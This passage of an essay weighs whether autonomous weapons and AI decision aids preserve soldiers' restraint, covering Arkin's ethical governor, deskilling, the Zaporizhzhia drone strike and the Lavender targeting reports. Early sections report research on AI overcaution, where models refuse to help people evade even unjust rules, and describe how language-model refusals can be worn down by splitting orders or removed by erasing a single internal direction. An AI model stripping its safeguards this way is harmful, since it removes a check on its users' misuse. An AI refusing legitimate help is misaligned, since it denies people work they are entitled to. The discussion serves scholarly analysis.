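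A determined commander could insist after a refusal, or split the order into innocent-looking steps. Mavi and colleagues sent each prompt as a single message with no follow-up, so their results do not show whether refusals would withstand either tactic. Li and colleagues gave the models conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, but they did so to simulate the confusion of battle, not a commander intent on a crime. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls current refusals encouraging but fragile, with no guarantee that they will persist in long exchanges, against hostile users or when a model acts with high autonomy. Refusal can also favor the wrong side. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or illegitimate, whereas the decent officers at Kafr Qasim helped people evade the curfew.

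### Who controls the refusal

A superior can threaten, punish or replace a soldier who refuses an unlawful order, but cannot directly remove the soldier's ability to refuse. A machine's developer first decides what it will refuse, and the armed force that buys it may then demand changes. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over reliance*, warn that states may rely too heavily on industry to make military AI "lawful by design". The opposite risk is that a state overrides the developer. Some companies refuse certain military uses, but Tech Policy Press' *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* argues that governments can seize the property of companies that object.

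A government may not need to go that far if developers have published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, because anyone with modest skills can then retrain the model to stop refusing. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that refusal in 13 open models depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. Erasing that pattern removed most refusals and left the models' other abilities nearly intact.

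A hundred soldiers given an unlawful order have a hundred chances to object, even if their judgments influence each other. A hundred copies of one model, given the same order and the same information, will mostly respond alike. A refusal that holds will hold in every copy, which is more than any army can expect of its soldiers, but if someone removes it or the model fails to recognize the crime, every copy will fail. Removing the refusal also attracts much less attention than punishing a soldier. The proceedings against Watada and Kelly took place in public, and both men could explain themselves, while a change to a weapon's software may leave only an entry in a classified log.

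## The claim that machines would be more restrained than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believes that armed robots could obey the law of war better than soldiers do under the same conditions, though not perfectly. If he is right, replacing soldiers with robots could remove professional restraint and still leave civilians safer.

### Arkin's argument

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, reasons roughly as follows:

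1. Soldiers commit many of their crimes out of fear, rage, revenge and the wish to stay alive.
2. Machines have no such feelings, and engineers can build them to place no value on their own survival.
3. Programmers can write the law of war and a mission's rules of engagement into a machine.
4. Machines could therefore break the law less often than soldiers do.

His claim about motives relies on the US Army's surveys in Iraq, in which soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as soldiers with low levels. Soldiers who had lost a member of their team also reported more violations.

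Arkin also expects that robots could carry better sensors than human eyes and combine information from many sources before firing. They need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into the story they already believe, which he thinks contributed to the *Vincennes* shooting down the Iranian airliner. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record and report their crimes, and its presence alone might deter some of them.

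He called his work very preliminary. The problems he listed as unsolved included translating treaties into a form a machine can reason with and telling combatants from noncombatants.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's proposal for encoding the rules is a piece of software he calls the ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. Before the mission, a person must authorize lethal force and accept responsibility for it. The process then has six steps:

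1. **Proposed attack.** The robot's control software proposes an attack on a target it has detected.
2. **Evidence.** The governor turns sensor and map data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a hospital". If the robot's certainty about the target is below a threshold set for the mission, it does not fire, and it can move to get a better look.
3. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares the statements with a list of forbidden attacks. The law of war is in long-term memory, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission, and the mission's rules of engagement are in short-term memory. One match is enough for a veto.
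4. **Orders.** The governor looks for an order that requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot does not fire, even if no rule forbids the attack.
5. **Proportionality.** The governor searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to anyone else. It then consults a table that rates the target's importance from 1 to 5. At level 1 the table allows no collateral damage, and at level 5 it allows a high level.
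6. **Release or veto.** The governor either releases the weapon or blocks the attack and reports which rule the attack would have broken.

Arkin's team tested a prototype in a simulator, with funding from the US Army. In one scenario, a drone detects enemy soldiers attending a funeral. Its control software proposes a strike, and the governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor selects a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

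In the taxi example, people made the hardest judgment before the mission, when they decided how important a convoy was and how much harm that importance could justify. The governor applied their decision. The team made up the values in the table for the demonstration. An army using the system would have to supply real ones, and would thereby decide what counts as "excessive" for a whole class of attacks before anyone had seen the taxi.

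An operator can override the veto. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that the system would send a message to military lawyers for review afterward, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. He did not know whether the Pentagon planned to use the design.

### Real soldiers and ideal ones

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who does not exist. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, describes this imaginary soldier as someone who perceives accurately, reasons well and keeps negative emotions under control. He cites psychological research on what real people do under stress:

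- Army Rangers and Navy SEALs went through simulated combat with little sleep. Their mental performance fell by more than alcohol intoxication would have caused.
- High anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 percent.
- Anxious police officers made almost twice as many wrong decisions about whether to shoot, up to nearly 20 percent, and some of the suspects they shot were surrendering.
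- Experienced naval officers judging whether approaching aircraft were a threat showed the same biases as trainees.

Heller also reviews attempts to train these biases away and finds that most have failed. This is consistent with the evidence that ethics training can change soldiers' attitudes, because a soldier can come to care more about civilians and still misjudge who is one.

The research is mainly about mistakes rather than crimes, but mistakes also limit what professional restraint can achieve. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Soldiers determined to spare civilians will still kill someone they mistake for a fighter. Professional norms help only if they lead soldiers to check again.

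Arkin's account of motives fits some crimes less well than others. The Australian patrols that murdered prisoners did so partly to initiate newcomers and raise their kill counts, and many of the policemen at Józefów killed to keep their standing with their comrades. This hardly weakens his argument, since a machine has no such motives.

Ordered violence is a bigger problem for Arkin's argument. He lists reasons why people kill civilians, including genocidal thinking, punishment of a population and strategic usefulness, and says that artificial intelligence does not think this way. But these are often a government's reasons, and a machine that doesn't share them can still carry out the government's orders.

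Heller replies that programmers could build in the basic rules so that no commander could override them. He adds that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to refuse them. He infers this from the number of civilians deliberately killed each year, although that number leaves out the killings that soldiers refused to carry out. Built-in rules would work against a rogue officer in an army that wanted the rules kept, but a government planning a massacre would order machines without them.

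Heller also doubts that mercy toward enemy soldiers is always good. When the British soldiers at Anzio scared off a German enjoying the spring weather, their sergeant complained that the man would now tell his friends where the trenches were. By this reasoning, little of value would be lost if machines never spared a lawful target. The bomber crew that Stigler let go home could also have flown again, though people who admire him will disagree with this reasoning.

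### A machine that can wait

Arkin's most persuasive point is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car coming fast has a few seconds to decide, and a wrong guess could kill him. A robot could let the car come closer. Heller gives the example of an enemy who has surrendered but might be reaching for his gun, and expects a machine to wait longer and gather more information before firing.

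A robot's advantage in restraint shrinks when it is protecting people. If it guards a convoy, each second it waits puts the soldiers behind it at risk, and Bell found that concern for comrades' lives was the hardest consideration to outweigh. The officer who sets how certain the robot must be before it fires faces the same choice in advance, away from the fighting.

A machine's restraint also depends on what the army using it wants. Don Howard, an American philosopher who defends Arkin's main point in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, notes that Arkin's robot holds its fire when in doubt, but that another military could make firing the default. He proposes making the legal reviews of new weapons that Article 36 of the Additional Protocol already requires stricter, and acknowledges concerns that some of these reviews are perfunctory.

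Some machines cannot wait long before attacking. A small drone that destroys itself when it attacks has no life to protect, but it can fly only until its battery runs out.

### Context and intent

A long-standing objection to encoding the laws of war in machines is that following those laws requires understanding people. Human Rights Watch gave the example of a frightened mother running after her two children and yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. It argued that a human soldier would recognize her fear and the children's game, while a machine might identify them as two armed people and a third running toward it.

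Heller answers that the law more often depends on what people do than on what they intend. Soldiers may attack someone in enemy uniform without knowing what he is thinking. They must spare someone who surrenders by a recognized sign, such as raising his hands, even if they suspect a trick. He therefore treats much of distinction as a matter of recognizing objects and gestures. In the toy-gun case, a machine might tell a toy from a rifle better than a soldier could, and it might translate what the mother was shouting.

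He concedes that a human would have a better chance of understanding the scene if the toys look real and she shouts nothing clear. But he then supposes that the boys are fifteen and the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a friend die, in which case the soldier may well shoot.

Heller's example of the recruit is a fair answer to anyone who imagines a perfect soldier. But he compares the recruit with a machine he expects to exist eventually, so his comparison favors the machine much as his opponents' comparison favors the human. His evidence on machine recognition includes a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with about 95 percent accuracy and a detector that identified certain weapons with nearly 95 percent certainty.

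Recognition has improved, but even 95 percent accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a detector is right 95 percent of the time about both armed and unarmed people, and that one person in 100 in a town carries a weapon. Among 10,000 people, it will correctly flag 95 who are armed and wrongly flag 495 who are not, so about five out of six people it flags will be unarmed. A soldier with the same accuracy would wrongly flag the same proportion, but would check far fewer people in the same time.

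Proportionality is even harder to judge. Heller agrees that machines will struggle to assess military advantage, and that there is often no common unit for comparing a destroyed tank with damaged civilian infrastructure. But he sees no reason to think soldiers make these judgments any better, and he expects precise weapons to reduce the problem by harming fewer bystanders.

Some rules, such as not firing on listed protected sites, are easy to write down. In October 2015, an American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed at least 42 people. Howard argues that a drone with Arkin's governor would have had the hospital's coordinates on its list of protected places and would not have fired unless a human overrode it. But the American crew had taken off without their list of protected sites, and a drone launched in the same hurry could lack it too.

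A list can also be out of date. In February 2026 an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 156 people, most of them children. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), a US inquiry found that the targeting data still showed the school as part of a military compound, though the two had been separated years earlier. A governor using that data would have allowed the strike even if it had a perfect rule against attacking schools.

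### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. Once it was close, its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognize. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

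The account depends mainly on Ukrainian officers and on experts who examined the wreckage of this drone and others. They found commercial Nvidia minicomputers and no antennas through which a pilot could have steered. They also said the code was unencrypted and showed what kinds of objects the drone would attack. The news outlet Meduza (2026) notes that the *Times* photographed two other drones, and that the *Times* article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Ukraine has an interest in the story, but the physical evidence supports it, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product.

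Programmers gave this drone a class of object to attack, so the strike helps test whether they can encode the law. Under IHL, a fuel tank is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank that supplies an armored unit may qualify and one at a city gas station normally does not, but the two can look the same to a camera. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets is likely a war crime. This targeting will also often lead drones to places where civilians gather.

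Arkin's governor might not have stopped the attack. The drone could have identified a propane tank with high certainty. Unless someone had listed civilian gas stations as protected, no prohibition would have applied, and the mission's orders would have required the attack. The proportionality step might have blocked it if the drone had detected the people nearby and its operators had rated the target as unimportant. The drone also hit a wall before it reached its target, so the deaths followed a navigation failure that no check on the choice of target would have caught.

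Arkin's defenders can fairly reply that nobody appears to have tried to encode the law in this weapon. Local air defense officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, and at military recruitment centers. If so, the software did roughly what its makers wanted. The case shows that a machine's restraint depends on the people who choose its targets, but it is weak evidence of what a conscientious army could build.

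Putting a pilot in control would not have guaranteed restraint either. In 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians around Kherson, whom they could see on live video. Still, a pilot watching the gas station could have seen people running and turned the drone away. This drone had no antenna, so nobody could call it off after launch.

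Kramer also reports that some experts think the law should eventually require AI in weapons, because bombs and artillery shells cannot detect what they will hit. A drone that recognizes propane tanks is more discriminating than a shell fired at the same block, but a comparison with a careful pilot is less favorable to the machine.

### Rules or virtues

Howard agrees with critics that no list of rules can cover every situation in battle. He wants machines to supplement Arkin's rules by learning morality from experience, much as children do, until they respond well by habit. Osiel describes officers acquiring restraint in a similar way.

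Arkin objects that a neural network trained this way is a black box. It cannot reconstruct the reasons for a decision, and its operator cannot reliably predict what it will do. Howard responds that people are unpredictable too, and that their explanations are often after-the-fact rationalizations. He asks why we should demand more of robots, and points to research on making such systems explain themselves.

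Investigators can at least compare a soldier's excuse with the testimony of the comrades who were there, as Brereton did in Australia. Machines would also need good examples to learn from, as much as young soldiers do. A force that trained its machines on records of its past operations would teach them its bad habits along with its good ones, and those records could include false reports that made unlawful shootings look lawful.

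Howard expects critics to say that people do not agree on which morality to teach the machines. He answers that moral diversity among robots is valuable, as it is among people, and that the law of war supplies enough common ground for weapons. Machines that had learned different habits would also be less likely to all make the same mistake. But an army could not then certify them as it normally certifies a weapon, by testing one and trusting the rest.

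### One flaw in every copy

Copies of one program can all make the same mistake when they identify targets, just as they can when they judge orders. Heller imagines an autonomous weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. If an army has deployed a thousand copies, every police station in the area is in danger.

An average error rate can hide the danger that machines of the same design will all fail in the same way. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill someone in 1 percent of engagements, independently of each other. In 1,000 engagements they will make about 10 such errors, and hardly ever more than 20. Suppose also that one machine design in 100 has a hidden flaw that makes it kill someone wrongly in every engagement, and that the others have none. An army that uses a single design for 1,000 engagements also has an expected 10 errors, but it has a 99 percent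 chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. An enemy who discovers the flaw could also trigger it deliberately.

On the other hand, engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every machine, whereas Heller's evidence suggests that armies can barely correct the biases of a single soldier. This benefit depends on someone noticing the first wrongful deaths, believing the reports and stopping the fleet, and at Zaporizhzhia the investigators were on the side under attack.

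### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when a machine would do less wrong than a soldier. The numbers are invented. For each engagement:

- *a* is the chance that a soldier commits an opportunistic crime.
- *e_h* and *e_m* are the chances of a wrongful error by a human and by a machine.
- *q* is the share of engagements in which the order is unlawful.
- *r* and *s* are the chances that a human and a machine refuse an unlawful order.

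When these chances are small, the wrongs per engagement are roughly:

- Human: e_h + a + q(1 − r)
- Machine: e_m + q(1 − s)

The machine does better when q(r − s) is less than a + e_h − e_m. The left side is what the army loses by giving up soldiers who might refuse. The right side is what it gains from a machine that commits no crimes of its own, adjusted for the difference between human and machine errors.

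Suppose that humans and machines make equally many errors, that soldiers commit an opportunistic crime in 0.5 percent of engagements, and that the machine never refuses. If soldiers refuse 10 percent of unlawful orders, the machine does better as long as fewer than 5 percent of orders are unlawful. If they refuse 50 percent, the limit falls to 1 percent.

If 2 percent of 10,000 engagements involved unlawful orders, soldiers who refused a tenth of those orders would carry out 180 and commit 50 crimes of their own, for a total of 230 wrongs, not counting errors. The machines would carry out all 200 and commit no other crimes. If 8 percent involved unlawful orders, the soldiers' total would be 770 and the machines' 800.

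The limit is sensitive to the error rates:

| Machine's error rate compared with soldiers' | Limit on unlawful orders if soldiers refuse 10% | Limit if soldiers refuse 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points lower | 10% | 2% |
| Equal | 5% | 1% |
| 0.4 percentage points higher | 1% | 0.2% |

Whether machines would be more restrained than soldiers depends heavily on who gives the orders. Arkin's case is strong for an army whose commanders rarely order crimes, especially since open refusal seems uncommon among soldiers. But when a government intends to kill civilians, soldiers' refusal is one of the few remaining checks, and using machines that never refuse removes it. This objection would not apply to machines that refused unlawful orders at least as often as soldiers do.

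Nobody knows the true values. Soldiers in the Iraq surveys reported their conduct over months, not per engagement, so *a* cannot be estimated from their answers. *r* must also be the chance that a refusal prevents the attack, which is lower than the chance that somebody objects, because a commander can often find another soldier.

The formula also assumes that the share of unlawful orders is fixed, but commanders who expect no refusals and no witnesses may give more of them. If 1 percent of orders are unlawful and soldiers refuse 10 percent of those, soldiers commit 1.4 wrongs per 100 engagements, not counting errors. If switching to machines raised the share of unlawful orders from 1 to 1.4 percent, the machines' advantage would disappear. The calculation counts the murder of one prisoner and the bombing of a full hospital as one wrong each, and it leaves out cases in which soldiers spare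 people they could lawfully kill.

Above all, the comparison measures wrongs per engagement, but the harm to civilians depends on the total number of wrongs. Suppose soldiers and machines both make errors in 1 percent of engagements, and the other numbers stay as in the last example. Soldiers then commit 240 wrongs in 10,000 engagements and machines commit 200. If machines are cheap enough that the army fights 12,000 engagements, the totals are equal. If it fights 20,000, the machines commit 400 wrongs, even though each engagement is safer than it would be with soldiers.

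Software has already increased the number of strikes in at least one campaign. Moffett reports that the Maven system helped the United States generate more than 1,000 targets a day in its war with Iran, and that American forces bombed more targets in the first 100 hours than the coalition against the Islamic State did in over six months. Maven supports human decisions, so this is not evidence about autonomous weapons themselves, but machines that don't need a person to approve each target would remove another limit on the pace. Some of the extra attacks might replace artillery or unguided bombs, which could spare civilians. Others would never have happened if soldiers had to carry them out.

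Heller, who rejects most objections to autonomous weapons, is most persuaded by a related one, that democratic governments may go to war more easily if machines reduce their own countries' casualties and perhaps civilian ones. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

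## How delegation changes the people who remain

People still decide where and when to launch an autonomous weapon, choose its settings and watch it on a screen. The third premise was that delegation takes the people who hold professional norms out of the decision. That could happen even with people in the command post, because they may lose the ability or the will to judge, or keep both but lack the time, information or authority to act on their judgment.

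### Judgment as a skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, calls the loss of ability "moral deskilling". Like Osiel, she follows Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues through practice, and applies it to the use of force. If machines decide whom to attack, soldiers stop practicing that decision, so experienced soldiers get worse at it and recruits never learn it.

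Armies often answer that a person will supervise the machine and can veto an attack. Vallor replies that supervisors need practice in making the decisions they review, and that they get very little if they have a fraction of a second for each veto or dozens of drones to watch. She doubts that simulators can provide that practice, because nothing real is at stake in them. The Australian cadets who heard recordings of themselves going along with simulated crimes said the exercise had taught them more than any other, so they might disagree.

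Sigurd Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that Vallor treats military virtue as if it had nothing in common with ordinary decency. If soldiers could learn to judge war only by experiencing it, most would never learn, because they see too little of it, and civilians would have no basis for overseeing an army. Vallor's own example of military virtue is Hugh Thompson, the pilot who intervened at My Lai, but Hovd points out that Thompson had been a Boy Scout, was active in his church and grew up in a Georgia family that denounced racism.

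Hovd also retells a story from *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In 2004 Scharre's sniper team was hiding near the Afghan border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six walked by with some goats, spotting for the Taliban. By Scharre's reading of the law, she was a lawful target. The team did not need years of combat to know that shooting her would be wrong, and nobody suggested it, even when they later discussed what else they might have done.

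Hovd's objection is strongest in cases like this one, where any decent person can see what is wrong. It is less persuasive for judgments of proportionality. Deciding whether destroying an ammunition truck justifies killing people in the clinic beside it takes knowledge of weapons, tactics and the likely alternatives, and people probably do learn that through practice. So automation may leave soldiers able to recognize a massacre but worse at the judgments behind most lawful attacks.

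### The evidence for deskilling

Vallor says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question. Machine tools devalued machinists' skills, but computers freed many office workers from filing and copying for harder work. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu (2026) defends her against critics who call military deskilling speculative or expect soldiers to become "differently skilled". He argues that deskilling is well documented in other professions, such as nursing, and that armies are unlikely to be an exception.

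A 2025 study of Polish doctors in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* gives his argument some support. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. It also measured how well doctors spot things on a screen, which is part of a drone operator's job but is not moral judgment.

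*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that few behavioral studies have examined automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, in the military. Its May 2025 experiment gave 236 West Point cadets an imaginary target-identification task, with help from an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared them with 702 members of the public. In an earlier analysis of the public survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, while those with the least experience tended to distrust AI.

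Experiments like these measure trust on a single occasion. To test Vallor's claim, researchers would have to follow officers for years and compare those who served in heavily automated units with those who did not. Nobody appears to have done this, so moral deskilling in armies remains a plausible prediction.

### Systematic killing

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), the political theorists Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz worry more about people's willingness to judge. They accept that soldiers kill civilians out of fear and rage, the motives that Arkin wants to remove. But some of the worst campaigns of killing were cold and orderly, and they think autonomous weapons will make such killing easier.

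They rely on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 how ordinary inhibitions against killing weaken. He described three mechanisms:

- **Authorization.** When a legitimate authority orders, encourages or quietly permits violence, people feel that the usual moral rules no longer apply and that the authority bears the responsibility.
- **Routinization.** An organization divides the killing into small, repeated tasks. People face fewer moments at which they have to decide anything, and they concentrate on doing their own task well.
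- **Dehumanization.** People stop seeing the victims as individuals to whom moral rules apply. Kelman thought the killers lose something as well, because they stop seeing themselves as people who make choices.

Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to weaken restraint in three ways. Operators would defer to the machine because they cannot follow its calculations and assume its decisions are better than their own. Killing would be divided among programmers, commanders and operators, so none of them need feel that they chose a particular death. And they would see the target as a set of data points that matched a pattern.

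The evidence here comes from older systems. In Vietnam, the US military measured progress by counting enemy dead, which rewarded soldiers for killing anyone who might pass as an enemy. Wayne Smith, an American medic, recalled that the body count gave troops an incentive to kill and ruined their values. The US drone program first targeted leading terrorists and later spent great resources on killing minor figures. An intelligence source said that analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector", the term for an identifier such as a phone number. President Obama said the machinery had become too easy to use, and that he had to remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice".

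These cases show that organizations can wear down restraint, but none of them involved an autonomous weapon. The soldiers in Vietnam were close to the people they killed, and the use of body counts still corrupted them. Obama said he had imposed reforms, so leaders can sometimes restore restraint. Renic and Schwarz add in a note that dehumanization in the drone program happened mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts describe the crews' work as intimate and stressful.

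The argument is stronger as a warning about ordered violence. Leaders who want to kill many people have to overcome the reluctance of those who carry out the killing, which is one reason the SS turned from shooting to gas. A machine has no reluctance to overcome, and its operators may never reach the point where they would have felt any.

### What distance gives back

Distance can also help, because a pilot who is in no danger need not shoot first and can wait, check and ask for advice. In *Virtues and Rules in War*, Rebera and Wood (2025) conclude that armies can hold such soldiers to a higher standard because they are better placed to think. Rebera and Wood disagree with those who say that remote pilots no longer need the traditional virtues, and their best example is a surrender.

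In 2023 Ukrainian drones hunted a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, up and down his trench until he came out with his hands raised and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trap but held off while their brigade's officers conferred. The officers decided to take him prisoner, and the Ukrainians guided him to their lines. The pilot who first made contact said that Anitin was an enemy, but "I still felt sorry for him".

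Anitin survived because someone was watching him, could interpret what he was doing and had time to call an officer. A remote pilot can meet all three conditions, but when a drone picks its own target after launch, nobody is watching unless someone has kept a link to it. Even a live picture does not guarantee mercy, as shown by the Russian pilots who hunted civilians around Kherson.

More time does not always lead to better judgment either. On February 21, 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for more than three hours, believing they carried insurgents toward an American special forces team. When analysts reported possible children, crew members doubted it. American helicopters then attacked the convoy and killed as many as 23 civilians. The Army's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, blamed the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional"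 reporting, among other failures. The crew was safe and had hours to think, but it used that time to look for evidence of what it already believed.

### Honor without risk

Many soldiers think honor requires facing danger. When the Pentagon made drone operators eligible for new combat honors in 2016, some in the armed forces still saw them as video game players. In *Risks, Robots, and the Honorableness of the Military Profession*, the military ethicist Peter Olsthoorn asks whether killing without risk can be honorable. The question matters for restraint because soldiers have long given honor as a reason for sparing people.

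The case against risk-free killing draws on Walzer, who holds that soldiers must try to avoid killing civilians and accept some danger to themselves in doing so. On this view, accepting danger proves that a soldier is serious about sparing civilians, and someone killing from a base in Nevada cannot offer that proof.

Olsthoorn replies that this can put soldiers' reputations above civilians' safety. Suppose a drone can fly low and slowly over a village, see clearly and wait, while a crewed jet has to come in fast. If the drone would kill fewer villagers, sending the jet to prove the pilot's courage would endanger both the pilot and the village. In his view, avoiding risk is wrong only when it shifts the risk to people the army should protect. He doubts that the vocabulary of honor suits drone warfare at all, and notes that it has as many drawbacks as advantages.

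The evidence suggests that drone crews are less detached from killing than they are often pictured. Peter Singer's *Wired for War* quotes one operator who compared the job to a video game and enjoyed it. But Reaper and Predator crews often watch the same person for days, see him with his family, and keep the camera on the body after the strike. Peter Lee, a British scholar whom Olsthoorn cites, suggests that the crew of a Tornado jet flying low over an enemy may be more emotionally disengaged than a Reaper crew thousands of miles away.

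In a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators that Wayne Chappelle and colleagues published in 2014, 4.3 percent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That is lower than most estimates for troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan, but the operators' symptoms could not have come from fear of being shot down. *Conscientious Centaurs* warns that soldiers who work closely with autonomous machines may also suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

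Distress suggests that crews still see the people they kill as people, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Renic and Schwarz. It does not show that crews refuse unlawful strikes or hesitate more than other soldiers. The distress also depends on the hours crews spend watching, so an operator who launches a swarm and later reads a list of destroyed targets would have much less reason to feel it.

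### Killing as a relation between persons

In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks there would be something wrong with delegating a killing even if the machine never hit a civilian. He agrees with Arkin that machines might eventually identify lawful targets more reliably than people in some settings, such as attacks on warships or tanks.

Sparrow's argument builds on Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we do to another person on purpose must be aimed at that person as a subject, even in war. A soldier who shoots an enemy machine-gunner can meet this standard, because the soldier attacks him for what he is doing and would have to stop if he surrendered. The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants follows from the same idea, because asking whether someone is a civilian means recognizing that he might have a right not to be attacked. When a machine selects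 the target, Sparrow says, nobody relates to the person it kills as a subject.

He then raises the main objection himself. A robot is not a moral agent, so perhaps it is only a tool and the officer who launches it does the killing. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away does not know who is there either, and most people do not think this alone makes the attack wrong. Heller similarly argues that autonomous weapons decide nothing and only carry out rules that people have programmed.

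In reply, Sparrow falls back on a weaker claim, that what counts as respect depends partly on shared understandings. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no pain, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Surveys show strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and Sparrow takes this as evidence that most of us think it treats the enemy like vermin. He admits that this argument from convention is weaker than critics of these weapons would like, but thinks it is enough to justify a ban.

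Conventions change, however. Medieval popes condemned the crossbow, and armies went on to adopt far deadlier weapons. If people got used to autonomous weapons, this version of the argument would lose much of its force. It also does not address how many civilians would die. Sparrow's objection to delegation does not depend on whether soldiers' norms prevent atrocities.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Schwarz criticizes talk of "responsible AI" for reducing responsibility to a list of legal requirements for a system. The word comes from a Latin root meaning to pledge something in return, so a responsible person answers to somebody. A targeting program may meet every requirement on the list without anyone feeling that they owe the dead an explanation.

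### Approval in form only

When software only recommends targets, a person still approves each attack, so professional restraint should be easier to preserve than with full autonomy. But *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the spread of modern AI into ordinary military operations is the more urgent problem. The most detailed public accounts of what human approval can involve in practice come from Israel's war in Gaza.

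In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on a system called Lavender, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, after a sample check suggested it was right about 90 percent of the time. According to the account Güneysu quotes, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One source described himself and his colleagues as a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Two sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks of the war.

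The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own rules.

Later reporting has confirmed parts of the account and left others open. In December 2024 the *New York Times* found that an order issued on October 7, 2023, the day of the Hamas attack on Israel, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. Most earlier strikes had faced far stricter limits. The *Times* also reported that the Israeli army often estimated how many civilians were near a target from phone use across the neighborhood rather than by watching the building. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had still obeyed the law.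 In 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that an Israeli military database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, at a time when Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. The army disputed the figures, and the list would leave out fighters the army had not identified by name.

This evidence does not show how many people died because of the software. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous sources, and other officers may have taken longer. But if the figures are roughly right, the human check could have done little. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If a tenth were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking that the target was a man would have caught few of them, because a mistaken match is usually another man.

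Güneysu sees an early form of moral deskilling in Gaza, and cites soldiers who filmed themselves mocking Palestinians or blowing up buildings. The inference is weak because soldiers have mocked their enemies in wars without targeting software, and most of those in the videos were not the officers who approved targets. Many Israelis were also grieving and angry after October 7, and commanders had loosened the limits on civilian deaths.

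Kelman's authorization fits the evidence better. One of Abraham's sources trusted a statistical system more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." If he is right, the coldness helped an angry army kill more people with less strain, whereas Arkin would expect it to protect civilians.

The rules mattered at least as much as the software. Commanders decided how many civilian deaths to accept and how much checking to require. They could have required an hour of checking per target, but they would have lost most of the speed that made the software attractive. The Israeli lieutenant who stopped a bombing in 2003 knew what the attack was for, and his superiors needed his report. An officer who sees a name on a screen and has 20 seconds to decide has the same legal duty, but would have almost no basis for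 refusing.

### An officer who got it wrong

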